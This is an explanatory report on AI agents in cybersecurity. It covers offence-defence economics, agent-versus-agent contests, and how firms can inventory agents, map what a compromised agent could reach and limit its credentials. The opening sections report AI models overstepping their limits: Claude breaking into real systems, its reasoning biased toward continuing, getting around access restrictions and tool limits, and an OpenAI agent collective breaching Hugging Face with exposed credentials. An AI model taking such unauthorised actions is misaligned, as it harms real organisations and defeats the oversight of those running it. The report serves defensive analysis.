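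Anthropic first said that Claude acted as it did because it believed everything it could reach was part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic revised that explanation and disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. It now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. When researchers replayed parts of the software-package incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

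Two other organisations reported similar behaviour in August. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, which Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes to a configuration error like the one in Anthropic's tests. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account. In the other case, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

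These incidents are easy to miss. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic itself didn't find the January incident until August. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious as those four, but other developers may not have searched as thoroughly.

### What the breach proves

OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of an "agent collective" attacking without authorisation, and "a critical shift in the security landscape". The claim to be first depends on the word "collective", because Claude had broken into real systems as early as January, working alone in each of Anthropic's four incidents.

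METR concludes that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of all the task assignments that agents gave each other. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others.

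SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* is more sceptical. It points out that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards, that the techniques were familiar, and that the agents relied heavily on exposed credentials once they were running code inside. It also warns that OpenAI's account was self-reported and also advertised its models.

METR has since answered part of that last objection with an investigation, although its researchers relied on data from OpenAI and had AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", do much of the reading. The Internet Storm Center also cites outdated benchmark results, in which the strongest models solved only 10–20% of hacking tasks. By OpenAI's count, models have now solved 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks at least once, though over many attempts.

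The two sides hardly disagree about technique. OpenAI writes that agent collectives "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and it recommends least privilege, strong authentication and several independent layers of control.

A stronger objection is that the agents ran with reduced safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI tested a model on ExploitGym with the instructions and software that customers get. In preliminary experiments, this setup could reduce how often the model compromised infrastructure by more than 100-fold. A company that uses a model this way should therefore expect the behaviour far less often than OpenAI saw it in July. But OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents. If participation in the attack had fallen by the same factor, about seven agents would still have joined in, though so few might never have found each other.

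The 100-fold figure is no reason to worry less about deliberate attackers, who write their own instructions and can run downloaded models without safeguards. OpenAI expects these attackers to adopt agent collectives. The attack on Perplexity a few months later was a modest version of this, since the attacking agents used Cairn to share what they learned.

The 14 tokens are good evidence for the argument that agents and loose credentials make each other worse. They were in a public dataset, and one agent's discovery became available to all the others. But the attack may not have depended on them. Anyone can open a free Hugging Face account, and in Anthropic's software-package incident Claude got an email address and registered an account on the registry by itself. The credentials on Hugging Face's own servers probably mattered more, because they let the agents go from a foothold on one machine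 to control of whole clusters.

Companies also need to know whether agents behave like this outside hacking tests. Impossible tasks occur in ordinary work too. For example, Ana's agent would face one if the contract amendment were missing from the file store. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a hacking challenge can be solved before they run it (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026), but an office worker can't check that every request is possible.

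The best evidence so far is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), which covers the company's everyday use of Claude as well as its tests. On real websites, some run by US government agencies, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its tools. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers this behaviour much less severe than the break-ins.

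## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Whether agents help attackers more than defenders is a question about the offence-defence balance, which compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing one. The published attacks give no success rate, so they can't settle the question. Researchers have instead reasoned from costs, set agents against each other in contests, and asked experts what they expect.

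In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, argued that analysts should weigh costs and benefits for two particular opponents, because skill and organisation matter as well as tools. Her main case was Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. She concluded that it very likely cost the attackers much more than the defenders, but that both sides valued the outcome at far more than they spent. An expensive attack can therefore still be worthwhile, and attackers can have the advantage over one opponent but not another.

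### When an attack pays

A thief should attack when the chance of success, p, multiplied by the value of the target, V, is more than the cost of trying, C:

p × V > C

Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) base the economic analysis in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* on this condition. The example below uses invented numbers to compare a skilled person with an agent that costs very little and nearly always fails.

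| | Skilled person | Attack agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $20,000 | $25 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 1% |
| Target must be worth more than | $200,000 | $2,500 |
| Attempts that $20,000 buys | 1 | 800 |
| Successes to expect for $20,000 | 0.1 | 8 |

The agent succeeds a tenth as often, but each attempt costs 800 times less, so a target can be 80 times less valuable and still be worth attacking. Small firms vastly outnumber large ones, so many firms that were once too small to be worth attacking become targets.

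Defenders can lower the agent's chance of success. Halving it would raise the threshold from $2,500 to $5,000. They can also lower V, which is how limits on credentials help most. Suppose the files that Ana's file-store token opens would fetch $3,000. Stealing the token is then worth a $25 attempt. If the token opened only the folder she was working on, worth perhaps $100, the attempt wouldn't be worth $25, even if the theft were just as easy.

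The formula doesn't cover spies and saboteurs, who don't value a target by its resale price. It also omits the risk of prison, which belongs on the cost side, though this risk may be small for criminals who run agents from abroad. V can change too. If agents let many more thieves steal card numbers, the price of card numbers will fall, and some small targets will again not be worth attacking.

Potter and colleagues' model adds a condition for defenders, who protect an asset only when p < 1 − D/V, where p is the chance that an attack succeeds, D is the cost of defence and V is the asset's value. If protecting a $2,500 asset costs $500, the owner keeps paying as long as an attack would succeed less than 80% of the time. They worry that cheap attacks will raise p until poorer defenders give up.

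But Potter and colleagues assume in their model that an owner who pays for no defence is certain to lose everything, which isn't true of most small firms. They also assume that the thief gains exactly what the victim loses, though they acknowledge that victims often lose much more, which gives owners a reason to keep paying for defence. Their forecast depends on an extra dollar spent on attack raising p by more than an extra dollar spent on defence lowers it. They infer this from general arguments about offence and don't measure it.

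### Why more investment can help attackers first

Agents make skilled work cheaper for both sides, which is much like both sides spending more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled how such increases affect ground invasions and attacks through software flaws. In both cases, increased investment by both sides favours attackers when investment is low, but favours defenders once it is high enough.

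In a simplified example, an attacker and a defender separately search a program that has ten flaws, and they are equally likely to find any given flaw. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker needs to find one that the defender missed.

| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw | The same, if one fix in five never reaches the target |
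|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

When both sides search badly for flaws, the attacker usually finds none. As both improve, the attacker starts to find flaws while the defender still misses many. The defender gains the advantage only when it finds nearly all the flaws.

The last column shows why the number of flaws software makers find is a poor guide to the balance. If one fix in five never reaches the target, the attacker's chance of success barely falls as the search improves. The example exaggerates somewhat because it treats each missed fix as independent. Missed fixes probably cluster at badly run firms, so well-run firms would do better than the column suggests and badly run ones worse.

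Whether attackers or defenders gain more also depends on who searches first and whether both sides find the same flaws. If they use similar models that find the same flaws, and defenders search first, attackers find only what defenders have already fixed. Potter and colleagues raise the possibility that randomness in models' output instead leads the two sides to different flaws. The number of flaws also isn't fixed, because programmers keep adding code. A company that writes code faster with AI could add flaws as quickly as it removes them.

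### The arguments for offence and the replies

The oldest argument that attackers gain more is that they need only one way in, while defenders must guard every one. The counterargument is that getting in is seldom the attacker's final goal. An intruder who needs five more steps, with an 80% chance of success at each, completes all five only about a third of the time, and each step gives the defender a chance to notice. This counterargument works well for a network divided into separate parts, but poorly for one where a single credential gives access to everything, as the shared administrator credential at Hugging Face apparently did.

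Attackers can also run many agents in parallel. Some evidence suggests that a shortage of skilled people used to hold them back. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment on Russian cyber operations in Ukraine. Within weeks of the invasion, the operators had used up their initial technical resources and fell back on cruder, more opportunistic methods. Agents would ease such a shortage considerably.

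Defenders can run many agents too, and they can gain more from each flaw they find than attackers can. A software maker that finds a flaw can write one fix for every customer, whereas an attacker has to break into the customers one at a time. Defenders also own the code and the logs, so they can test software before releasing it and study records that outsiders can't see.

Potter and colleagues point out that large organisations usually have more computing power than a lone attacker. Regional utilities and volunteer software projects do not, and AI-generated findings can make their work harder. According to Just Security, the maintainers of cURL, an open-source tool, stopped paying outsiders to report flaws after a flood of low-quality AI-generated reports.

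Attackers lose little when an attack fails, because they can try again. When a defensive system fails, it either immediately disrupts legitimate work or misses an attack, which may let an intruder in. But defenders can also tolerate failure while searching for flaws, because a model can propose a hundred suspected flaws and an automatic test can discard the false ones.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, explains that such tests work best for memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, because these flaws crash the program or set off an automatic checker. The tests don't work for a missing permission check, because detecting one requires knowing who was supposed to have access. This is a problem for organisations with many deployed agents, because the safety of those agents depends heavily on permissions.

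Attackers can change their tools without anyone's approval, while a hospital has to check that a patch won't stop its equipment from working. Slow patching puts defenders at a disadvantage, but some defences don't require changing the software. For example, a firm can require a second proof of identity, so that a thief can't log in with a stolen password alone.

Attackers can also use tools built for defence. Potter and colleagues list many such overlaps. A program that finds flaws so that the owner can fix them will also find them for an attacker, and one that writes and tests patches can help to write exploits. The attack on Perplexity, for example, used the free testing framework Cairn. The benefit to each side depends on who uses the tool first. A defender who uses it first permanently removes the flaw from every machine that installs the fix. But publishing a fix also shows attackers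 where the flaw was, and exploit_agent was built to take advantage of this.

### Whether known disciplines are enough

If agents only speed up known techniques, as many practitioners think, the established remedies should still work.

This is right for some remedies. Perplexity's servers checked every request for permission. If such a check has no exceptions, it works as well at 200 requests a second as at one, so sending more requests doesn't help an attacker.

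Other remedies depend on people reacting in time. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites an analysis of 3,549 flaws matched with exploits. In 2018, the median exploit appeared 771 days after its flaw became public. That delay fell to 68 days by 2021 and about five by 2023, and had disappeared by 2025. A firm that installs patches once a month would have fixed most of these flaws before an exploit appeared in 2018, but would have been too late for most in 2025.

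The paper claims that human-paced security is finished, but Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops security agents and would benefit if that were true. Most of the fall came before 2023, when agents could do little hacking, so they can't have caused that part. The analysis also covers only flaws for which somebody produced an exploit. In Mosk's data on about 177,000 published flaws, attackers are known to have exploited only about 1% within two or three months. So a firm's main difficulty is identifying the few flaws it has to patch very quickly.

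Security measures that a firm applies almost everywhere give less protection when attackers can make many more attempts. Suppose a firm properly limits 99% of its credentials and leaves 1% with far too much access. An intruder who has time to try five stolen credentials has about a 5% chance of finding one with too much access. An agent that can try 300 before anyone notices has a 95% chance, so limiting 99% of credentials is no longer good enough.

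The established remedies are therefore still right, but many firms apply them too slowly or with too many exceptions. A firm that reviews access once a year and handles urgent requests by email would have to change a lot to do the same things within minutes and without exceptions, and it probably couldn't do so without automation.

### What experts expect

Potter and colleagues surveyed researchers and practitioners in AI and security. On average, respondents expected the balance to favour attackers by 31.7% within two years, 12.8% within five and 0.46% within ten. Zero means neither side has the advantage.

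The percentages must be averages of numerical ratings. They can't be the margin by which experts who favour attackers outnumber the rest, because no question had more than 46 respondents, so one person would count for over 2%, and one of the figures is only 0.46%. The ratings have no unit such as dollars or breaches, so 31.7% doesn't mean that attackers will succeed 31.7% more often. The downward trend is more informative than any single figure, and the second decimal place in 0.46% is meaningless with so few respondents.

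The sample is also weak. The researchers emailed colleagues and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 129 people who opened it, 34 finished. Respondents answered in 2025, before the strongest current models existed, and their two-year forecast runs into 2027.

In June 2026, the National Academies forecast the same sequence, but said defenders may gain later only if there is sustained investment and coordination. Galvin (2026), in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, quotes Paul England, who co-wrote the forecast, as saying that the central task is to "shorten the interval between these two regimes". The National Academies publication is a rapid consultation with no formal findings, and it warns that there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's cyber capabilities. It also cites Potter and colleagues, so the two sources are not entirely independent.

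The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats it as uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

The same is true of a 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", systems that could run, from start to finish, operations that now take tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. Writing in Just Security, the team that wrote it expects such agents to deepen attackers' existing advantage in speed, but says it is "not yet clear precisely how" they will shift the balance. Extending current trends, the team estimates that such agents could be feasible before 2030. In one of those trends, according to the security firm Irregular, leading models' scores on expert-level hacking challenges rose from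 near zero in mid-2025 to 60% by late autumn.

The view that attackers gain first is fairly common among experts, but much of their agreement probably comes from shared reasoning. The arguments that attackers can tolerate failure, don't need approval and need only one way in appear in both the survey paper and the consultation. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggested the sequence years before anyone could observe it.

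### Contests between agents

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between AI agents to test whether attackers or defenders gain more. The matches took place on Hack The Box, a site for practising hacking. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws. Each team had one Claude Sonnet 4 agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's. Teams scored points for capturing hidden files and for keeping their own services running.

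Since each match had two teams, there were 46 results for attack and 46 for defence.

| Result | Teams that achieved it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 of 46 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 of 46 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 of 46 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and the attacker never got in | 7 of 46 | 15.2% |

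Agents patched significantly more often than they broke in (p = 0.019, meaning a gap this large would be unlikely if the true rates were equal). The difference was not significant under the two stricter definitions of defence. Balassone and colleagues conclude that agents have no inherent advantage in attack.

The lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. Under the strictest definition, attackers were 13 percentage points ahead, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points behind to 30 points ahead. These results are consistent with either a large advantage for attackers or none. The 46 results are also not fully independent, because both teams in a match had the same machine.

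The choice of definitions matters even more. The strictest definition of a successful defence requires a patch, so a defender who patched nothing counts as a failure even if nothing went wrong. Defenders succeeded only 15.2% of the time by that definition, but attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, or 72%. Getting in is also a low bar for a successful attack. Only six attackers went on to capture an ordinary user's file, and only one captured the administrator's, although more time might have helped.

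The contest also gave defenders advantages and disadvantages that they wouldn't have in a real company. They had full administrator rights and could change anything immediately, while the attackers started with only an internet address. But the defenders had no time to prepare. Points for keeping services running decided eight of the 11 matches that had a winner, and defending agents often damaged their own systems and lost such points by changing settings that had nothing wrong with them.

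People sometimes had to redirect the agents during the matches. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested, and they end by urging defenders to adopt open-source software of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4 was released in May 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The finding most likely to still apply to newer models is that a patch can cause an outage, which is why real organisations test patches before installing them.

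### When defenders get a stronger model first

The contest gave both sides the same model at the same time, whereas Mosk studies a real case in which defenders got a stronger one first. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. Mosk compares these companies with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from using its models.

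The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. Most of the fall was in zero-days, defined here as flaws that attackers were already using when the flaws became public. The chance that a disclosed flaw was a zero-day fell by about 70%.

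The exploited share fell by more than half because the company disclosed more than twice as many flaws while attackers exploited as many as before, so the drop does not show that defenders prevented any attacks. The result is still good news, because disclosing a flaw tells attackers about it, and the extra disclosures did not lead to more exploitation. It is unknown whether attackers would eventually have found the same flaws. If they would have, the number of exploited flaws should start to fall as the remaining ones become harder to find.

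Mosk's comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose which companies got access and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, though Mosk finds no sign that those rules or their effects changed around the launch. The data also record when software makers published fixes, but not when customers installed them.

The case shows what can happen when defenders have a head start, but head starts may be short. Mosk cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the best Chinese models did about as well on hacking tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier. The companies with access were also among the best-resourced defenders in the world. A small firm that uses their software benefits only once it installs the fixes.

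### What would show a shift

Some figures that people cite as signs of a shift could rise whichever side is gaining. The number of disclosed flaws grows when defenders search harder. The number of attempted attacks grows when attempts become cheap, even if nearly all of them fail. A falling success rate can also hide a rise in the number of successes. In the example with the $25 agent, the rate fell from 10% to 1% while the expected number of successes for the same money rose 80-fold.

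Better measures would follow the costs and what each side gets for them.

| Measure | If attackers are gaining | If defenders are gaining | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' cost per successful intrusion | Falls | Rises | Researchers rarely see attackers' spending |
| Size of the smallest firms that criminals bother to attack | Falls | Rises | Small firms report fewer attacks |
| Price of stolen access and working exploits | Falls as supply grows | Rises | Weak demand also lowers prices |
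| Number of flaws that attackers exploit | Rises | Falls | Some exploitation goes unnoticed |
| Total losses plus spending on defence | Rises | Falls | A few huge incidents can dominate |

It would also be useful to know the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of disclosure, because it shows whether attackers or defenders are finding flaws first. In the analysis that Mayoral-Vilches cites, the share of flaws with an exploit by the day of disclosure rose from 19% in 2018 to 54% in 2025, which favours attackers. Mosk's fall in zero-days favours defenders, but the two findings are compatible because the first covers flaws with known exploits across the industry up to 2025, while the second covers every disclosed flaw at a few large companies in 2026.

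That contrast is a reason to track these measures separately for different kinds of defender, as Slayton's definition would suggest. A software company with early access to the strongest models could become much harder to attack in the same year that a regional utility running old software becomes much easier to attack. An average of the two could show no change.

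## Working out what a compromised agent could reach

Limiting a credential's access makes it less worth stealing, but a firm can't limit access it doesn't know about. So its first defensive task is to list its agents and work out what an intruder could reach through each one. An agent is compromised when an outsider can use its access, whether through stolen credentials or prompt injection.

### Finding the agents

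No single system lists every agent. Ana's IT department could start with the firm's accounts at AI companies, because each API key there should belong to some program. The mail and file services record which programs employees have given access. Databases and cloud systems list their service accounts, and network logs show which machines contact AI companies. Each search misses some agents. An agent that runs on a downloaded model may never contact an AI company, and one that a salesperson pays for personally won't appear in the firm's accounts.

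Staff often set up agents unofficially. For *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. In the past year, 82% of their organisations had discovered agents they didn't know about, and 41% had done so more than once. The agents were most often in internal scripts and automation (51%), on AI platforms that offer custom assistants and plugins (47%), and in business software with built-in automation (40%), so those are good places to look.

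These discoveries don't necessarily contradict the 68% of organisations that said they could see their agents well, though the Alliance thinks they do. A firm that finds unknown agents may have just searched thoroughly, which gives it reason to be confident, and a firm that never looks won't find any. Token Security, which sells tools for finding agents, paid for the survey. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 21% of organisations kept a real-time list of their agents, and 32% kept one that lagged behind. The rest had no list yet or weren't sure.

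The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the joint guidance that CISA and its foreign counterparts published in May, recommends regularly comparing the list with the agents actually running and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on the list. This gives staff a reason to register their agents, since an unregistered one stops working.

But a firm can only refuse agents it can recognise. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people commonly give agents their own login details, and that agents running on employees' computers are hard to list centrally. The systems these agents use can't easily distinguish them from the employees. In *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, Baron (2026) found that 31% of organisations let agents act under a person's identity, and that only 32% could very clearly distinguish agents' actions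 from people's. The survey had 228 respondents, and its sponsor, Aembit, sells access management for agents.

### What to record about each agent

An agent's record has no settled format, and Booth and colleagues asked industry which details are essential. Roy Katmor, who runs the security company Orchid, suggests five in Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026): owner and purpose, tools, credentials, effective authority (what the agent can actually do), and behaviour when it runs. A security team also needs expiry dates and a list of the outside text the agent reads, since any of that text could carry a prompt injection.

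| Field | Entry for Ana's agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | Ana, or the head of sales if she leaves |
| Purpose | Handle customers' requests and correct their records |
| Credentials | Model API key, mail token, file-store token, database API key |
| Scopes | Read all of Ana's mail and files; change any customer record; use the firm's AI account |
| Expiry | Tokens: when the refresh tokens expire. API keys: never |
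| Outside text it reads | Customers' emails and attachments |
| Last used | Today |

Expiry dates are easy to get wrong. The record should give the refresh token's lifetime, because an intruder who takes that token can keep using it to fetch new mail tokens. The record should also identify each credential without including the key or token, because an inventory that contained them would be a valuable target for attackers.

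Katmor recommends comparing each agent's approved purpose with what it does. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of surveyed enterprises had seen agents go beyond what they were meant to do. But many firms lack the records to make this comparison. Only 49% of organisations can audit every action their agents take, according to *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026). *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that four in ten companies haven't even worked out how agents that use their APIs should log in.

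### Following access from one system to the next

Defenders can then turn the records into a graph, a diagram in which agents, credentials and systems are points. An arrow runs from one point to another if the first gives access to the second. An agent's reach is every point an intruder can get to by following the arrows from that agent. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on agents' permissions, describes a similar definition.

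To find what a compromised agent could reach, the security team lists every system the agent's credentials open. It then searches those systems for more credentials, adds the systems those open to the list, and repeats until it finds nothing new.

Suppose Ana's firm has another agent, which reads the sales database and posts a weekly summary in the staff chat. The firm keeps the database password in a secrets store, a service that holds passwords and keys for programs. Whoever set up the agent let it read the whole store.

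| Round | What the intruder can newly open | Systems reached, besides the store |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The sales database and the staff chat | 2 |
| 1 | 40 systems whose passwords or keys are in the store | 42 |
| 2 | 158 more, using a cloud administrator's key found in round 1 | 200 |

The agent needs only two systems for its work, but it can reach every system that the secrets in the store unlock. If the store gave it only the database password, an intruder could reach two systems instead of 200.

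A list of an agent's own permissions doesn't show everything it can reach. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts services that will act for an agent as part of the agent's reach. An agent that can't delete a backup itself might be able to ask such a service to delete it, or get a credential that allows the deletion from a service that issues them. Telling the agent not to do this doesn't remove its access.

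A compromised agent can also reach data indirectly through other agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, describes agents that pass tasks to other agents with different credentials and receive the results. The first agent gains no new permissions, but it can still get data it couldn't open itself. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that if each agent passes on no more access than it has, a compromised agent further down the chain can't reach more than the agents above it. This guarantee doesn't apply if the receiving agent uses broader credentials of its own.

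The graph also needs arrows into the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to a firm's finances, email and contracts. An intruder who compromises a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. A review of only the tool's own permissions would have rated it as low-risk.

Even a careful graph shows only the minimum a compromised agent could reach. It leaves out unknown software flaws, which the agents that attacked Hugging Face combined with stolen credentials. It also leaves out any passwords the search missed, and NIST warns that keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs.

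### The chance that some agent is compromised

Suppose a firm has 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given month, and that these chances are independent, so one compromise makes another no more likely. Each agent has a 99.9% chance of getting through the month, so the chance that at least one doesn't is:

1 − (0.999)^1000 ≈ 63%

Over a year, at least one compromise is almost certain. To bring the monthly chance down to 5%, the firm would have to make each agent about twenty times less likely to be compromised.

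Limiting access may be easier. If the compromised agent's credential opens 200 systems, the intruder can reach all 200. Replacing it with a credential that opens only two leaves the chance of a compromise at 63%, but limits the intruder to those two systems.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts a formula from banking to express this. A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the debt it would lose, and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, multiply the chance that an agent does harm by the severity of the harm and by how far it extends. Severity matters because some systems are more valuable than others, so two that hold payroll and customer payments could matter more than 198 that hold meeting notes.

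The 0.1% is an invented figure, and surveys don't provide a real one. One Cloud Security Alliance survey found that 65% of organisations had an agent-related incident in the past year, and another found that 47% had a security incident involving an agent. Neither figure gives the chance that a particular agent is compromised, and some of the incidents may have been agents' own mistakes.

### When many agents fail together

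The 63% depends on the agents failing independently, which is unlikely if they have a lot in common. Text that misleads one agent will often mislead others that use the same model, and an attacker can rent that model to practise on. If many agents use the same tool, a malicious update to it can compromise them all at once.

Now suppose the only danger is a flaw that all 1,000 agents share, and that attackers have a 0.1% chance of exploiting it in a given month. Each agent is as likely to be compromised as before.

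| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents compromised per month | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one compromise in a month | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more in the same month | About 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |
| Agents compromised in the worst realistic month | A handful | All 1,000 |

The shared flaw makes both quiet and disastrous months much more likely. It also makes narrow credentials less helpful, because an intruder who compromises 1,000 agents, each with access to a different pair of systems, can reach 2,000 systems. Narrow credentials still limit what the intruder can do in each one.

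An intruder who compromises any one of the agents sharing a credential gets access to everything it opens. If each agent independently has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given month, a credential shared by 50 agents has about a 5% chance of being stolen that month. If all 1,000 agents share it, the chance is 63%. OpenAI's test agents shared a credential.

Compromises can also spread between agents. If each compromised agent compromises 0.5 others on average, one initial compromise produces about two in total. If the average is 0.9, the total is about ten, and above one the compromise can spread through much of the network. Nagaraj and Lee's model has such a threshold, and in it a compromised agent can spread the compromise by persuading other agents as well as through technical connections. The access graph should therefore show which agents read each other's messages.

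Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that adding more agents doesn't reduce the risk from a model they all share. This follows from their assumption that one fault can affect every agent, and their numbers are illustrative. In practice, planted text can't directly mislead an agent that never reads outside text, so a flaw in a shared model would probably compromise only some agents.

A firm could run half its agents on one model and half on another. If the models had separate flaws that were equally likely to be exploited, each failure would affect half as many agents, but failures would happen about twice as often. The split is worth making if losing all the agents at once would be more than twice as bad as losing half of them, as it might be if the other half could keep the business running. It helps much less if both groups share a tool or an administrator's key.

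### What to retire and restrict first

Unused agents are the easiest to deal with. Pogorelec reports that Arrakis Security, a security company, measured thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run in 60 days, and 44% hadn't run in 180. Outsiders could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents by sending a request to a web address that didn't check who had sent it. These measurements are better evidence than survey answers, though Arrakis's customers may not be typical.

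The 180-day figure is the safer guide, because an agent that prepares quarterly accounts looks dormant after 60 days. If a firm retired 440 of its 1,000 agents, the monthly chance of at least one compromise would fall from 63% to 43%, assuming dormant agents were as likely to be compromised as the others. Retiring an agent has to include revoking its credentials, since a thief can use a key whether or not the agent is running. Only 21% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

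Of the remaining agents, those that read outside text and can reach many systems should come first. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research arm, suggests aiming to ensure that a compromised agent exposes no more than a compromised user would. This is a reasonable first target, but it isn't strict enough where users have too much access. A firm should also look for single arrows that add a lot of reach. Cutting the sales-report agent off from the rest of the secrets store removes 198 systems from its reach, while trimming its permissions in the sales database removes none.

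Restrictions can also go too far. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an account of a year of agent deployments in which agents with too little access made decisions from incomplete information. It recommends making ordinary access read-only as a first step, which prevents many destructive mistakes. But an attacker can steal credentials with read-only access to a secrets store, so even that access should be restricted.

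Some signs of a bad inventory show up without a full graph.

| Sign | Why it matters | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| An account has no owner | Nobody knows whether it is safe to switch off | 9% of organisations have no clear owner for agents' access (Baron) |
| An agent never uses some of its scopes | An intruder could use them | 74% agree that agents often get more access than they need (Baron) |
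| Many agents use one key or account | Revoking it stops all of them, and logs may not show which one acted | 43% of organisations use shared accounts for agents (Baron) |
| A key never expires | A stolen copy works until somebody cancels it | 19% of agents had such keys or tokens in their settings (Pogorelec) |
| Nobody knows when a key was last replaced | Former staff or old programs may still have copies | 33% don't know how often agents' credentials change (Baron) |

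An agent may need a permission only at the end of the year, so a scope that looks unused may not be safe to remove. If the firm is unsure about a scope, it can switch it off, tell the owner, and restore it if something stops working. If the account has no owner, the firm has to find one first or accept that it may discover the account's purpose only when something breaks.

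## Giving agents identities and limited credentials

Once a firm has listed its agents, it has to decide which identity each one uses. An agent can use its user's login, have its own account, or act under a delegation that names both the user and the agent. Suppose Ben, who works in accounts at Ana's firm, has an agent that checks suppliers' invoices.

If the agent signs in as Ben to check an invoice, it can do everything Ben can, including approve payments, which the task doesn't require. The finance system logs the agent's actions under Ben's name, so if $40,000 goes to the wrong supplier, an investigator can't tell whether Ben or the agent sent it. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, traces the problem to OAuth, which assumes that a person is present to consent and that a single program will use the access. Neither assumption holds for agents, so developers who apply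 OAuth to them unchanged end up reusing the person's token or giving the agent a broad API key.

If the agent has its own account, the log shows which actions were the agent's but not who asked for them, as in Ana's customer database. The account also needs enough access for everyone who uses the agent, so each of them can use all of that access. An intern who isn't allowed to see supplier contracts could ask the agent to summarise one. Security people call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. A separate account is still the right choice for work that nobody in particular requested, such as a nightly search for duplicate invoices.

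Under a delegation, the agent can do only what appears on all three of these lists:

allowed actions = what Ben may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what Ben has delegated

Ben is allowed to approve payments, but he hasn't delegated that authority to his agent, so the agent can't approve them. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which sets out rules for agents' permissions, requires the service to check the agent's identity and the authority delegated to it at every request. If Ben moves to another department and loses access to invoices, his agent should lose that access too.

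| Arrangement | What the agent can do | Name in the log | Difficulty in assigning blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's login | Everything Ben can | Ben | Ben's actions look the same as the agent's |
| The agent's own account | Everything the account permits, whoever asks | The agent | The person who asked may be missing |
| Delegation | What Ben, the agent's permissions and the delegation all allow | Ben and the agent | The log may not show what Ben asked for |

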